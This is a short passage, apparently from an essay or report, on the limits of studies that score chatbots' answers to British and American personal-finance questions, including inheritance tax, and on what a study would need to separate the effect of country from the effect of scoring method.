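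Only a study that scored the same answers by both methods could show whether omissions usually cost people money or mostly concern details they could sort out later. If it also asked the same models matched British and American questions, it could separate the effect of the country from the effect of the scoring. Nobody can yet tell whether a chatbot that fails Saturn's questions about inheritance tax would do equally badly on American ones, or whether the Americans in the simulation would have fared as well if a wrong tax rule could cost them money.
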